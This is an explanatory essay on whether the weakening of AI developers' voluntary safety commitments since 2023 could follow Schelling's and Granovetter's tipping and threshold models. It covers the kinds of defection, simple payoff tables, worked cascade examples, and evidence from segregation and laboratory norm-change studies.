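# Schelling's Tipping Model and the Collapse of Voluntary Safety Commitments among AI Developers

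## What AI developers promised and what counts as defection

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, publish what they find and, in some cases, stop work on a model they cannot make safe. No law required these promises. Several of the leading developers have since weakened theirs, often citing competitors as a reason.

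The economist Thomas Schelling's tipping model describes how a group's behaviour can change suddenly without anyone planning it. Each member changes course once enough others have, and each change brings the next member closer to doing the same. If the model applies to AI developers, a few retreats could quickly lead developers to abandon most of the remaining promises. Whether it applies depends first on what the developers promised.

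### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises. The companies would attack their own models to find flaws and let outsiders do the same (red-teaming). They would share information about risks with one another and with governments, and guard the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). They would reward outsiders who report flaws, make AI-generated audio and images recognisable, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. They would also study risks to society and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

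Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and the White House called them "an important bridge to government action". That regulation never arrived. In January 2025 the new administration revoked the federal AI safety requirements that Biden had set by executive order. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nothing undid the companies' own commitments, but that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor whether the companies complied.

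In the July round, the promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then released, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, so they hardly bound a company some way behind the leaders. In the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), they covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

The next promises came on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) includes Zhipu of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates alongside the large American developers. Four more companies joined later. Before the next summit, held in France in February 2025,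 each signatory was to publish a safety framework setting out the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. The signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is a pause pledge, meaning a commitment to stop developing or deploying a model if stated safeguards are not in place. Under the full text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company's approach "may evolve in the future", provided that the company makes the change and its reasons public.

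The frameworks are company documents, and the earliest, Anthropic's, was published in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The documents are similar but differ in their conditions for a pause. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight. Six have both, and Cohere's has neither.

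### The if-then form

Most of these policies follow a logic that a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, describes in general terms. If a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development until Y is ready. This approach is attractive because people who disagree about how soon a dangerous capability will appear can still agree on what should happen if it does. Those who doubt it will appear soon expect the policy to require little more than testing.

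Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) places a model at "AI Safety Level 3", or ASL-3, if access to it would substantially raise the risk of a deliberately caused catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already allow. For example, the model might be able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. A model also reaches ASL-3 if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and operate unaided. Anthropic promised two safeguards for ASL-3 models. Before training one, it would harden its security until criminal or terrorist groups were unlikely to be able to steal the weights. It would deploy one only after leading experts had tried and failed to extract seriously useful help with biological weapons.

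The policy also sets out when Anthropic would pause training. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better methods, had grown fourfold. It aimed to have the tests trigger with a sixfold margin before the danger point. If a test triggered and the security measures were ready, training could continue. If they were not, Anthropic would pause training and analyse the risk. If the model was close to the danger point, training would stay paused until the measures were in place.

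The condition became relevant in May 2025, when Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. The company explained in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required the higher standard if it could not show that a model was safely below the threshold. The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic did not have to carry out the harder half of its promise, which was to stop. In general, a developer gives up little under a pause pledge until a model meets the condition, so it can hold the pledge for years without anyone learning whether it would honour it.

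### Four kinds of defection

Defection here means withdrawing, weakening or breaking a safety commitment, whether openly or quietly. Developers can do this in four ways.

A developer may rewrite the promise. Companies revise these documents often, and most revisions are not retreats. METR's *Published company policies* contains nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and the middle of 2026. Some revisions plainly are retreats, such as Anthropic's removal of its unilateral pause pledge in February 2026. Anthropic published an explanation, but *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to such frameworks, found that the same revision dropped a promise about deleting model weights that the announcement did not specifically mention. Many cases are harder to judge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) tracked updates by xAI and Google DeepMind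 and reports that some made commitments vaguer or weaker without clear justification. It also cautions that a company can simplify its public text while tightening its internal practice, and that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or weakened its commitment.

A developer may instead keep the text of a promise but reinterpret it to demand less. If-then promises are vulnerable to this because the company itself usually decides whether the "if" has come true. Anthropic's 2023 procedure allowed it to conclude, after a test had been triggered, that the test was too cautious, and then to write a new one and continue training. That could well be the right decision in a given case, but it could also be a retreat, and outsiders would have difficulty telling which. Vague wording makes the problem worse. Wang and colleagues turned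 the White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and two of them independently scored sixteen companies. The two scorers agreed on only 76% of the 480 judgements, even though they used the same rubric.

Breaking a promise means acting against it while it still stands as written. This is in principle the clearest kind of defection, but it is hard to prove. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define tests for the next level, ASL-4, before first training an ASL-3 model. After the release of Claude Opus 4, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused the company of retreating from its original promises. One reader accepted that Anthropic had changed its original commitment but asked whether the release had technically broken it, given that the company had never determined that the model was at ASL-3. The answer determines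 whether the release counts as breaking the promise or as following a revision of it.

Finally, a developer may let a promise lapse by missing the deadline without withdrawing the promise. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six Seoul signatories had published no framework by December 2025, ten months after the agreed deadline: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had published a summary of its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

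Any count of defectors depends on which of these kinds it includes. Of the sixteen original signatories to the Seoul promises, four had published nothing by December 2025. The number rises to six if it includes IBM and Samsung, whose documents are not frameworks for severe risks from advanced models. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test at the February deadline and found that ten companies had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. Meta was among the ten, although it had published a framework. Counting only companies that openly deleted a pause pledge would give a far smaller number from the same group.

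Companies' silence also makes it harder to tell whether they broke their promises. Wang and colleagues gave sixteen companies an average score of 53%, ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple, and eleven scored zero on protecting model weights. But they scored only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. A zero on that measure means there was no public evidence that the company kept its promise, which is weaker than proof that it broke it.

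What counts as defection matters in a tipping model because each developer reacts to the number of peers that have defected. That number was already substantial in early 2025 if lapses by smaller firms count, but it stayed low for longer if only open retreats by the leading developers count. A company that never published a framework also fits the model poorly, because others may take it as an example but it had no policy of its own to abandon in response to them.

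### When one defection gives a reason for another

Writers on these promises often describe the developers' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Wildeford does this in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay from the Paris summit of February 2025. He argues that everyone gains if all the companies are careful, but that one company can move faster and spend less if it cuts corners while the others are careful. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the same point in a sentence, describing safety spending as a cost that rivals can undercut. The table below gives the payoff to one developer facing one rival. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

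| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival keeps its promise | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer keeps its promise** | 3 | 0 |
| **Developer defects** | 4 | 1 |

If the rival keeps its promise, a developer gets 4 by defecting and 3 by keeping its own. If the rival defects, the developer gets 1 by defecting and 0 by keeping its promise. Defecting is therefore better whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both defect and each gets 1, when each would have gotten 3 if both had kept their promises.

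In a coordination game, each side does best by matching the other. Reducing the payoff for defecting against a rival that keeps its promise, from 4 to 2, is enough to create such a game.

| Coordination game | Rival keeps its promise | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer keeps its promise** | 3 | 0 |
| **Developer defects** | 2 | 1 |

With these payoffs, a developer does best to keep its promise if its rival does (3 rather than 2) and to defect if its rival defects (1 rather than 0). Mutual promise-keeping and mutual defection are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do. If a developer believes its rival will keep its promise with probability *p*, keeping its own is worth 3*p* on average and defecting is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Keeping the promise is better as long as *p* is above one half. News that lowers *p*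 from 0.6 to 0.4 reverses the decision, even though the costs of safety have not changed.

Tipping needs payoffs of this second sort, in which choices are reinforcing, meaning that they become more attractive to each actor as more of the others make them. In a prisoner's dilemma, a rival's defection hurts a developer but gives it no new reason to defect. Several developers might still retreat in the same month, for instance because an outside event had made safety more expensive for all of them, but none of them would have caused the others to retreat. In some situations, defection may also make further defection less attractive. If customers value a careful supplier more when careful suppliers are scarce, each defection makes it more rewarding for the remaining developers to keep their commitments, and the retreat slows down by itself.

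Which table describes AI developers is an empirical question that the popular label does not settle. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development (2019)* identifies five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate. Four correspond to cells of the tables: a large shared benefit when all cooperate, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small advantage from defecting alone, and a large shared harm when all defect. The fifth is trust, which is the *p* of the calculation above. Wildeford's essay contains reasons to think that the advantage of defecting alone may be modest. A company that backslides in public risks anger and government action. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent also look at what similar companies usually do, so a company that defects alone cannot point to common practice in its defense, as it could if many others had defected. But Wildeford also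 observes that companies can withdraw from a voluntary commitment whenever they like and face "minimal immediate repercussions", which is a reason to put the payoff for defecting alone closer to 4.

The question is whether the promises of 2023 and 2024 failed suddenly, or still could, with each defection triggering the next. Such a cascade is possible only if developers keep their promises partly because others do, and notice when others stop.

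## How a threshold cascade works

The idea of tipping comes from the study of American cities. The political scientist Morton Grodzins observed in Scientific American's *Metropolitan Segregation* (1957) that white residents who tolerated a few Black neighbours began to move out once the Black share of a neighbourhood or apartment building passed a critical level. He called this level the "tip point", which later writers changed to "tipping point". The level varied between cities and neighbourhoods, but Grodzins believed that the vast majority of white Americans had a tip point. Property dealers already knew the effect and called it "tipping a building".

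Grodzins added that once a neighbourhood had begun to change from white to Black, the change rarely stopped or reversed. Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, noted that tipping may itself be nearly universal and irreversible, or it may only speed up a change that was coming anyway. The same doubt applies to a run of abandoned safety commitments. Settling it requires knowing how a group behaves when each departure does help to cause the next.

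### Schelling's two models

The best-known model in Schelling's paper uses a checkerboard. He scattered 138 pieces of two kinds at random over a board of 208 squares. Each piece stood for a person who wanted at least half of their neighbours in the eight surrounding squares to be of their own kind. Schelling moved every discontented person to the nearest empty square that satisfied them, and continued until nobody had a reason to move. On average, about half of a person's neighbours were of their own kind at the start, and about four-fifths were in one of the final arrangements, although nobody had asked for more than half. When people demanded only about a third, the separation was slight.

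This is what people usually mean by "the Schelling model", although Hegselmann shows in *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda* (2017) that the social scientist James Sakoda had devised a more general checkerboard model in the 1940s. Schelling's checkerboard fits safety commitments poorly because people on the board react only to their neighbors, and everyone of the same kind has the same preference. A discontented person can also move to a better place on the board, but an AI developer that dislikes what its competitors are doing cannot move to another industry.

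Schelling's bounded-neighbourhood model is closer to the case of voluntary safety commitments. In it, everyone is either inside or outside a single fixed area. Those inside react to the mix of the two groups across the whole area, and each person has a different limit on the share of the other group they will accept. The least tolerant leave first, which shifts the mix against those who remain and may push the next least tolerant past their own limits. Schelling remarked that living in the area could equally stand for belonging to a club, a university or a voting bloc. It could also stand for being one of the companies that keep a safety commitment.

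In Schelling's first example, an area has 100 white and 50 Black potential residents. Tolerance in each group ranges evenly from people who would accept nobody of the other colour to people who would accept being outnumbered two to one. The 25 most tolerant people of each group could live there together and all be content. But this mixture attracts more people until one group begins to outnumber the other, and the least tolerant members of the smaller group leave. This shrinks their group further, so more leave, until none remain. Only an all-white or an all-Black area is stable. The textbook chapter *Residential Segregation* (2009) calculates that a single resident can decide which group remains. An area that starts with five white and eight Black residents ends up all Black, but one that starts with five white and seven Black residents ends up all white.

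Schelling also found that the tipping point can be far from the typical person's limit. Even if most residents would accept a minority of about 20%, the cascade tends to begin at a quite different percentage. The tipping point depends on how many people have low limits and whether their departure is enough to make people with slightly higher limits leave too.

### Granovetter's equation

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) extended Schelling's idea of a threshold to any yes-or-no choice whose costs and benefits depend on how many others make the same choice. His examples include joining a strike, adopting birth control and walking out of a dull lecture. A person's threshold is the share of the group that must act before that person does. At that point the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs.

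The coordination game in the previous section shows one way a threshold could arise. If a developer has many rivals, and its payoff is the average of what it would get against each one, the break-even point of one half becomes a threshold of 50%. If the payoff for defecting alone were 2.5 instead of 2, the threshold would fall to one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, every developer has a threshold of zero.

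Earlier writers often described crowds as a prisoner's dilemma between one person and everybody else. Granovetter objected that this works only if everyone has the same preferences, and that game theory usually has everyone choose at the same time. Thresholds allow people to differ and to act in sequence, but they leave out how much each person likes the final result. Including that requires full payoffs, like those in Schelling's 1973 paper on choices that affect others. Because thresholds omit it, a cascade can lead a group to a result that few of its members want. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think stealing cars was right or particularly want to do it, but joined in because they would have lost status by refusing.

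Let F(*x*) be the share of actors whose threshold is at most *x*. If a share *x* has defected so far, the defectors in the next period will be the actors with thresholds at or below *x*, so next period's share is F(*x*). Applying F again gives the share for the period after that. The process stops when it reaches a share where F(*x*) = *x*, because that many defectors is enough to keep the same actors defecting but not enough to recruit anyone else.

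On a graph of F, the horizontal axis shows the share that has defected now, and the vertical axis shows the share that will have defected in the next period. The two shares are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve never falls from left to right. Defection grows where the curve is above the diagonal and shrinks where it is below. The resting points are where the curve crosses the diagonal. The curve is typically a stretched S that drops below the diagonal near the bottom, climbs steeply back through it in the middle, and crosses it again near the top as it levels off.

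The steepness of the curve at a crossing determines whether nearby shares move toward the crossing or away from it. The textbook chapter *Threshold Models* (2009) gives an example in which thresholds are spread evenly between 10% and 60%. Between those values F(*x*) = 2(*x* − 0.1), and the resting points are 0%, 20% and 100%. If 25% have defected, the share rises to 30%, 40%, 60% and then 100% in the following periods. If the process starts at 15% instead, the share falls to 10% and then to zero. In both cases the distance from 20% doubles each period until the share reaches 0% or 100%, because the slope of the curve is 2.

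Each period multiplies a small distance from a resting point by the slope of the curve there. If the curve is flatter than the diagonal, its slope is below 1, so the distance shrinks after a small disturbance and the group returns to the resting point, which is therefore stable. If the curve is steeper than the diagonal, the resting point is the critical mass, and the group moves further away from it in whichever direction it was pushed.

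A temporary push can therefore have a permanent effect. In *Threshold Models of Interpersonal Effects in Consumer Demand*, Granovetter and Soong (1986) give the example of a company whose customers buy partly because others do. The company can cut its price briefly, push sales past the critical mass and then restore the old price without losing the new customers. Similarly, a few months of unusual commercial pressure could lead enough AI developers to abandon their commitments that others follow, and the commitments would not return when the pressure ended.

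Mutual influence does not always create a critical mass, however. In another example from *Threshold Models*, a quarter of the group would act whatever the others did, an eighth would never act, and the remaining thresholds are spread evenly, so that F(*x*) = 0.25 + 0.625*x*. This curve is flatter than the diagonal everywhere and crosses it only once, at two-thirds. From a start of zero, the share rises to 25%, 41%, 50% and 56%, then approaches 67%. Influence more than doubles the number of people who act, but there is no point at which a small change would greatly alter the outcome. If one more person in a hundred acted regardless of the others, the final share would rise by less than three percentage points. Evidence that AI developers copy one another's retreats would therefore not be enough to show that they are near a tipping point. That would also require evidence that their thresholds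 are close enough together to make the curve steep.

A group can also collapse because its thresholds slowly shift. *Residential Segregation* holds the number of Black residents in Schelling's neighbourhood constant and tracks only the white residents. With 25 Black residents, the white population is stable at about 85 out of a possible 100. With 35 it is stable at 77, and with 50 it is stable at 50. With more than 50, no white residents remain. As the number of Black residents rises, the stable crossing and the critical mass move towards each other until they meet and disappear. The same could happen to AI developers if safety commitments became steadily more burdensome for all of them. A long period with few retreats would then end in a rapid collapse, with no event large enough to explain it.

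### Why similar groups end differently

Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people in a square, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. This brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join, and the riot would end there. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, even though the two crowds differ in only one person's threshold.

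Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, show that a cascade reaches everyone if, at every level of participation short of the full group, the number of people with thresholds at or below that level is greater than the level itself. The cascade stops at the first level where this fails. In a group whose members all have a threshold of 1, everyone is eager to act, but nothing happens because nobody will go first. The crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 is far more reluctant, with an average threshold of 49.5, yet everyone in it riots.

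Granovetter found the same fragility in a less artificial group. He gave 100 people thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and changed only the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds were spread. When the standard deviation was below about 12.2, no more than about six people rioted. Just above that value, nearly all of them did.

Chance also affects who is in the crowd. Granovetter supposed that crowds of 100 form at random in a city whose residents have thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 99%. About 37% of these crowds would contain nobody with a threshold of zero, and another 14% would contain exactly one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1%. More than half would therefore produce at most one rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city exactly. In a group as small as the leading AI developers, the arrival, merger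 or failure of one company could matter just as much.

### Ten developers, round by round

In a simple example, ten developers have all made the same promise. Four of them would each defect once three others had. The next four would defect one each at four, five, six and seven defectors, and the last two would never defect. No developer has a threshold of zero, so none would defect first, and all ten keep the promise indefinitely unless an outside event makes at least one defect.

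Suppose that two of the developers with a threshold of 3 drop the promise for their own reasons, such as a new chief executive or a shortage of money. The remaining eight see two defectors, but none of them has a threshold that low, so they all keep the promise.

Suppose instead that three of these developers leave. The fourth now has the three defectors it needed, and the count goes on rising.

| Round | Defectors at the start | Who defects | Defectors at the end |
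|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | The last developer with threshold 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | The developer with threshold 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | The developer with threshold 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | The developer with threshold 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | The developer with threshold 7 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | Nobody | 8 |

The critical mass is three defectors. On the graph, F stays at zero up to two defectors and jumps to four at three defectors, so it goes from below the diagonal to above it without touching it. It meets the diagonal again at eight defectors.

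The number of developers that abandon their promise is poor evidence of how much the average developer cares about safety. An observer who saw eight of the ten leave would probably conclude that most of them had never taken the promise seriously, while someone who saw only two of the same ten leave would conclude that the industry was firmly committed. Even the five developers that defected in the chain had been willing to keep the promise while one or two rivals broke it.

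The two holdouts remain because no number of defections would move them. Other developers can keep their commitments because the cascade stops before it reaches their thresholds. If the developer with a threshold of 5 had a threshold of 6 instead, the chain would stop after the second round. Five developers would have defected, and nobody would be willing to be the sixth. Three of the five holdouts would have kept their commitments only because one developer's threshold was slightly higher.

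The example also shows why a collapse is hard to undo. If only two developers leave and their private reasons later disappear, each sees just one other defector and has cause to return to its promise. If the private reasons disappear after the full cascade, each of the original three sees seven other defectors, well above its threshold, so all eight developers stay out.

### What the model assumes

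The calculation assumes that each of the ten developers makes a yes-or-no choice. Real developers can retreat in part, and rivals have to decide whether that counts as defection. In the example above, two open withdrawals and one ambiguous revision could count as two defections or three. If rivals count three, only two developers end up keeping their promise, instead of eight.

The model also requires thresholds to stay fixed while the cascade runs. Granovetter treated a threshold as specific to a situation, and assumed only that it would often stay the same long enough for the process to finish. The arrival of police at a riot, for instance, changes the risks of joining and therefore people's thresholds. A riot lasts hours or days, but the AI developers' promises have been in force for years, and in that time the developers' products, finances and governments have all changed.

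An outside event that pushes several developers to defect at about the same time, called a common shock, can produce what looks like a cascade. Granovetter borrows an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people on a street open their umbrellas at the same moment because it has started to rain. Granovetter accepts that a few people may open theirs partly because others have, but he regards the threshold model as in effect falsified where nearly all thresholds are at 0% or 100%. The order in which people act is not enough to tell a cascade from a response to a common shock. One can always assign each person a threshold equal to the number who acted earlier, but Granovetter calls this tautological, since any sequence of events would fit.

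The model also assumes, for simplicity, that more defection never makes defection less attractive. Granovetter and Soong relax this assumption by giving people an upper threshold, beyond which they stop participating. Someone may buy a fashionable product when 20% of friends have it and lose interest when 90% do. In a group with both kinds of threshold, participation may never settle and may swing between high and low. An AI developer could have an upper threshold if its customers prize careful suppliers when they are scarce.

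Everyone in the basic model counts equally, so a small company's retreat has the same effect as a market leader's. Granovetter shows that unequal weights can change a person's decision, using an example in which friends count double. A person with a threshold of 50% is in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 have joined a riot. If the others were all strangers, this person would stay out. But if 20 of the 100 are friends and 15 of those friends have joined, the rioters count as 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins.

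In the model, actors also join exactly when participation reaches their thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko replaced this rule with a probability of joining that rises as participation approaches a person's threshold. A little randomness made the results more predictable, because one missing person was less likely to stop a cascade. It could also start a cascade in a group where nobody had a threshold of zero. Both effects were much stronger in larger groups, so chance is probably less likely to bridge a gap in the thresholds of ten developers than a gap in those of a large crowd.

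A cascade also requires people to see what others have done. Schelling's residents always know the exact mix of their neighbourhood. Granovetter considers what happens when people hide their choice, as villagers may if they fear being known as one of the few who use birth control. Enough people may have acted to pass many others' thresholds, but the others do nothing because they do not know this. Similarly, a developer that weakens its policy without announcing the change may not prompt its rivals to follow. If the facts later become public all at once, several rivals could pass their thresholds on the same day.

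In Schelling's basic model, residents respond to the present mix of their neighbourhood, not to what they expect it to become. He knew that real residents look ahead. In one neighbourhood of about 700 houses, the sale of a third house to a Black family convinced everyone that the area would become mixed. A year later Black families had bought 40 houses, and two years after that they were in the majority. When people act on forecasts, a cascade starts once enough people have left to make others expect one, and each early departure strengthens that expectation.

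Schelling added that people leave early only if they would lose something by leaving late. Homeowners, for example, may fear a fall in prices or a long wait for a buyer. In the ten-developer example, two defections could be enough to make a third developer defect if they convinced it that more were coming and that it would lose by waiting. A developer that waits may lose ground to faster rivals, but the first to break its promise is likely to face the most public anger.

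## Whether real groups tip as the model says

The most data for testing Schelling's model comes from American neighbourhoods, because the US census records who lives where every ten years. If the model is right, neighbourhoods that began a decade with a minority share just above a critical level should have lost far more white residents than those that began just below it.

### Neighbourhoods

Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008), in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, looked for this pattern between 1970 and 2000. Their data covered 36,000 to 40,000 census tracts in each decade, each with about 4,000 people, across more than a hundred metropolitan areas. For each tract, they compared the minority share at the start of a decade with the change in the number of white residents over that decade.

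Economists call a sudden break in such a relationship a discontinuity. Most other influences on where people move, such as incomes or the type of housing, should change gradually as the minority share rises, so a smooth curve can account for them but not for an abrupt fall. The researchers therefore add a single step to the curve at the suspected tipping point, and the height of the step measures the size of the sudden change in white residents' behaviour.

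Nobody knows in advance where the step should go, and it may differ between cities. Card and colleagues searched for it in two ways. One method tried every minority share up to 50% and kept the one where a step fitted the data best. The other, which they preferred, took the share at which a tract's white population grew at the average rate for its city. Any noisy set of points has a largest drop somewhere, so a researcher who finds the drop and measures it in the same data will report tipping too often. Card and colleagues therefore used a random two-thirds of each city's tracts to find the tipping point and measured the drop only in the remaining third.

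They found that white population growth, measured as a percentage of a tract's original population, was 12 points lower just beyond the tipping point in the 1970s, 14 points lower in the 1980s and 7 points lower in the 1990s. The average tipping point was a minority share of about 12% in the 1970s and 14% in the 1990s. It was higher in cities where white residents expressed more tolerant attitudes, as Schelling's model implies. In Pittsburgh in the 1980s, however, white population growth varied smoothly with minority share, with no sign of a break.

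Their tipping point is the level beyond which no mixture is stable, as in the slow shift of thresholds described in the previous section. Tipping goes in only one direction. In a follow-up study, Card and his co-authors found that tracts below the tipping point attracted both white and minority residents, so they did not drift back to being all white. If companies behave similarly, an industry could have a few defectors for years without compliance either collapsing or becoming complete again.

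Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, used the same census database and reached the opposite conclusion. He fitted one flexible curve to about 41,000 tracts, relating each tract's white share in 1970 to the change in that share by 2000. In Schelling's model, tracts with a white share above the tipping point should become whiter, and tracts below it should lose white residents until few or none remain.

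Easterly's curve had a different shape. The white share fell in mostly white tracts, including the whitest, and rose only where few white residents already lived. When he let the level of the curve vary among 202 metropolitan areas, only Johnson City, Tennessee, had a tipping point. The white share fell by at least 50 percentage points in nearly a tenth of the tracts, but Easterly thought this was mainly because white people were moving from central cities and inner suburbs to outer suburbs.

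Part of the disagreement comes from what each test can detect. A break at one point shows that neighbourhoods near it are unstable, but not how far their makeup will shift. Easterly imagines a white population in which a third of people want a neighbourhood at least 30% white, a third want 60% and a third want 90%. This produces three tipping points, yet crossing one of them takes the neighbourhood only as far as the next resting point. Card and colleagues' method would find a break there but could not distinguish it from a complete collapse. Easterly's method traces the whole path, but he acknowledges that it does not estimate a separate tipping point for each city from the data. If one city tips at 6% and another at 15%, a single curve averages the two drops into a gentle slope.

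The two studies also measured change against different baselines. Card and colleagues compared each tract's white population growth with that of nearby tracts in the same city, while Easterly looked at whether the tract's white share rose or fell. The nonwhite population of these areas nearly tripled over the period while the white population grew by 15%, so a tract could gain white residents and still become less white. Such a tract could look stable in Card and colleagues' study but appear to be losing its white majority in Easterly's.

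More recent work has weakened the case for tipping. A step in the curve can appear because white residents leave tracts above the tipping point or because they move into tracts below it, and Schelling described only the first. Davis, Easton and Thies (2024), in *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change*, re-examined Chicago in the 1970s, where Card and colleagues had found one of their most striking breaks, at a minority share of 5.7%. They concluded that white people moving into thinly populated suburbs had produced the break. When they applied newer statistical methods and included only tracts whose total population had grown by no more than 60%, the steps across all cities shrank to about zero.

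The 2025 version of their paper is less sweeping and reports small or insignificant tipping effects in urban areas far from existing minority neighbourhoods, and effects less than half as large as the earlier estimates in areas close to them. Some neighbourhoods therefore probably did tip, but fewer and less dramatically than the popular account suggests.

This dispute matters for companies because researchers could not tell from a sharp fall in numbers what had caused it, even with tens of thousands of neighbourhoods to compare. Only twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, too few for anyone to locate a discontinuity, so a statistical test of this kind cannot settle whether AI developers tip.

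### Laboratory groups

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by forming many similar groups and changing one thing at a time. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired players at random and showed them the same picture of a face. Each player typed a name for it, and the pair earned money if their names matched and lost money if they did not. Players saw only their own choices and their partners', but every group soon settled on one name.

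The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the group, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where they made up between 25% and 31%, most of the other players adopted it. In one pair of groups, the group that adopted the new name had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

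A quarter of a group can overturn a convention, even when matching the majority pays, because of chance and short memories. Players behaved roughly as if they remembered their last twelve encounters and chose the name that would have earned the most in them. Suppose that 15% of a group always uses the new name and everyone else uses the old one. The chance that at least seven of a player's last twelve partners used the new name is about 0.07%. With 25%, the chance is about 1.4%, about twenty times higher. Each player who switches makes others more likely to switch, and once enough have switched, the change sustains itself.

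Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal value, and their model gives a higher critical mass if people remember more encounters. Their result therefore does not establish that three defectors among twelve AI developers would be enough to make the rest abandon their commitments.

In Centola's experiment, players had no reason to prefer one name over another. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment on groups that had a reason to change. It involved 1,020 students in 54 groups, most of them of 20 people. In each round, players met a random partner and chose blue or green. Everyone earned more from blue at first, so blue became the norm. Players' preferences then switched to green one by one, at random times, until the whole group would have been better off with green. But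 players still paid a penalty for choosing a different colour from their partner, and the penalty grew with the number of people in the group who had chosen the partner's colour.

The payoffs determine the critical mass. Let *b* be the extra amount a player earns from green, *p* the largest possible penalty and *q* the share of the group choosing green. A player who chooses green meets a blue partner with probability 1 − *q*. If the penalty is then *p*(1 − *q*), the player loses *p*(1 − *q*)² on average. By the same reasoning, a player who chooses blue loses *pq*² on average. The average penalty for green therefore exceeds the one for blue by *p*(1 − 2*q*). Green is the better choice when *b* is larger than this difference, which means when *q* is above 0.5 − 0.5*b*/*p*. The critical mass is 43% of the group if *b* is 14% of *p*, and 30% if *b* is 40% of *p*.

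To reach the critical mass, a group needs players who switch early and bear the penalties because they hope to speed up the change. Andreoni and colleagues predicted from simulations that groups would have enough of these players if the critical mass was below about 35%, and too few if it was higher. They ran six groups in each of nine conditions.

| Condition | Critical mass | Groups that changed to green |
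|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty for a mismatch | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of players' preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for those who led the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

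The model correctly predicted the outcome for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four conditions. *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the researchers' summary on VoxEU, reports that no more than a fifth of players in the baseline groups ever abandoned blue, although eventually nearly everyone would have preferred green. Players who could set the penalties made matters worse by raising them over time, apparently to avoid the cost of a messy transition.

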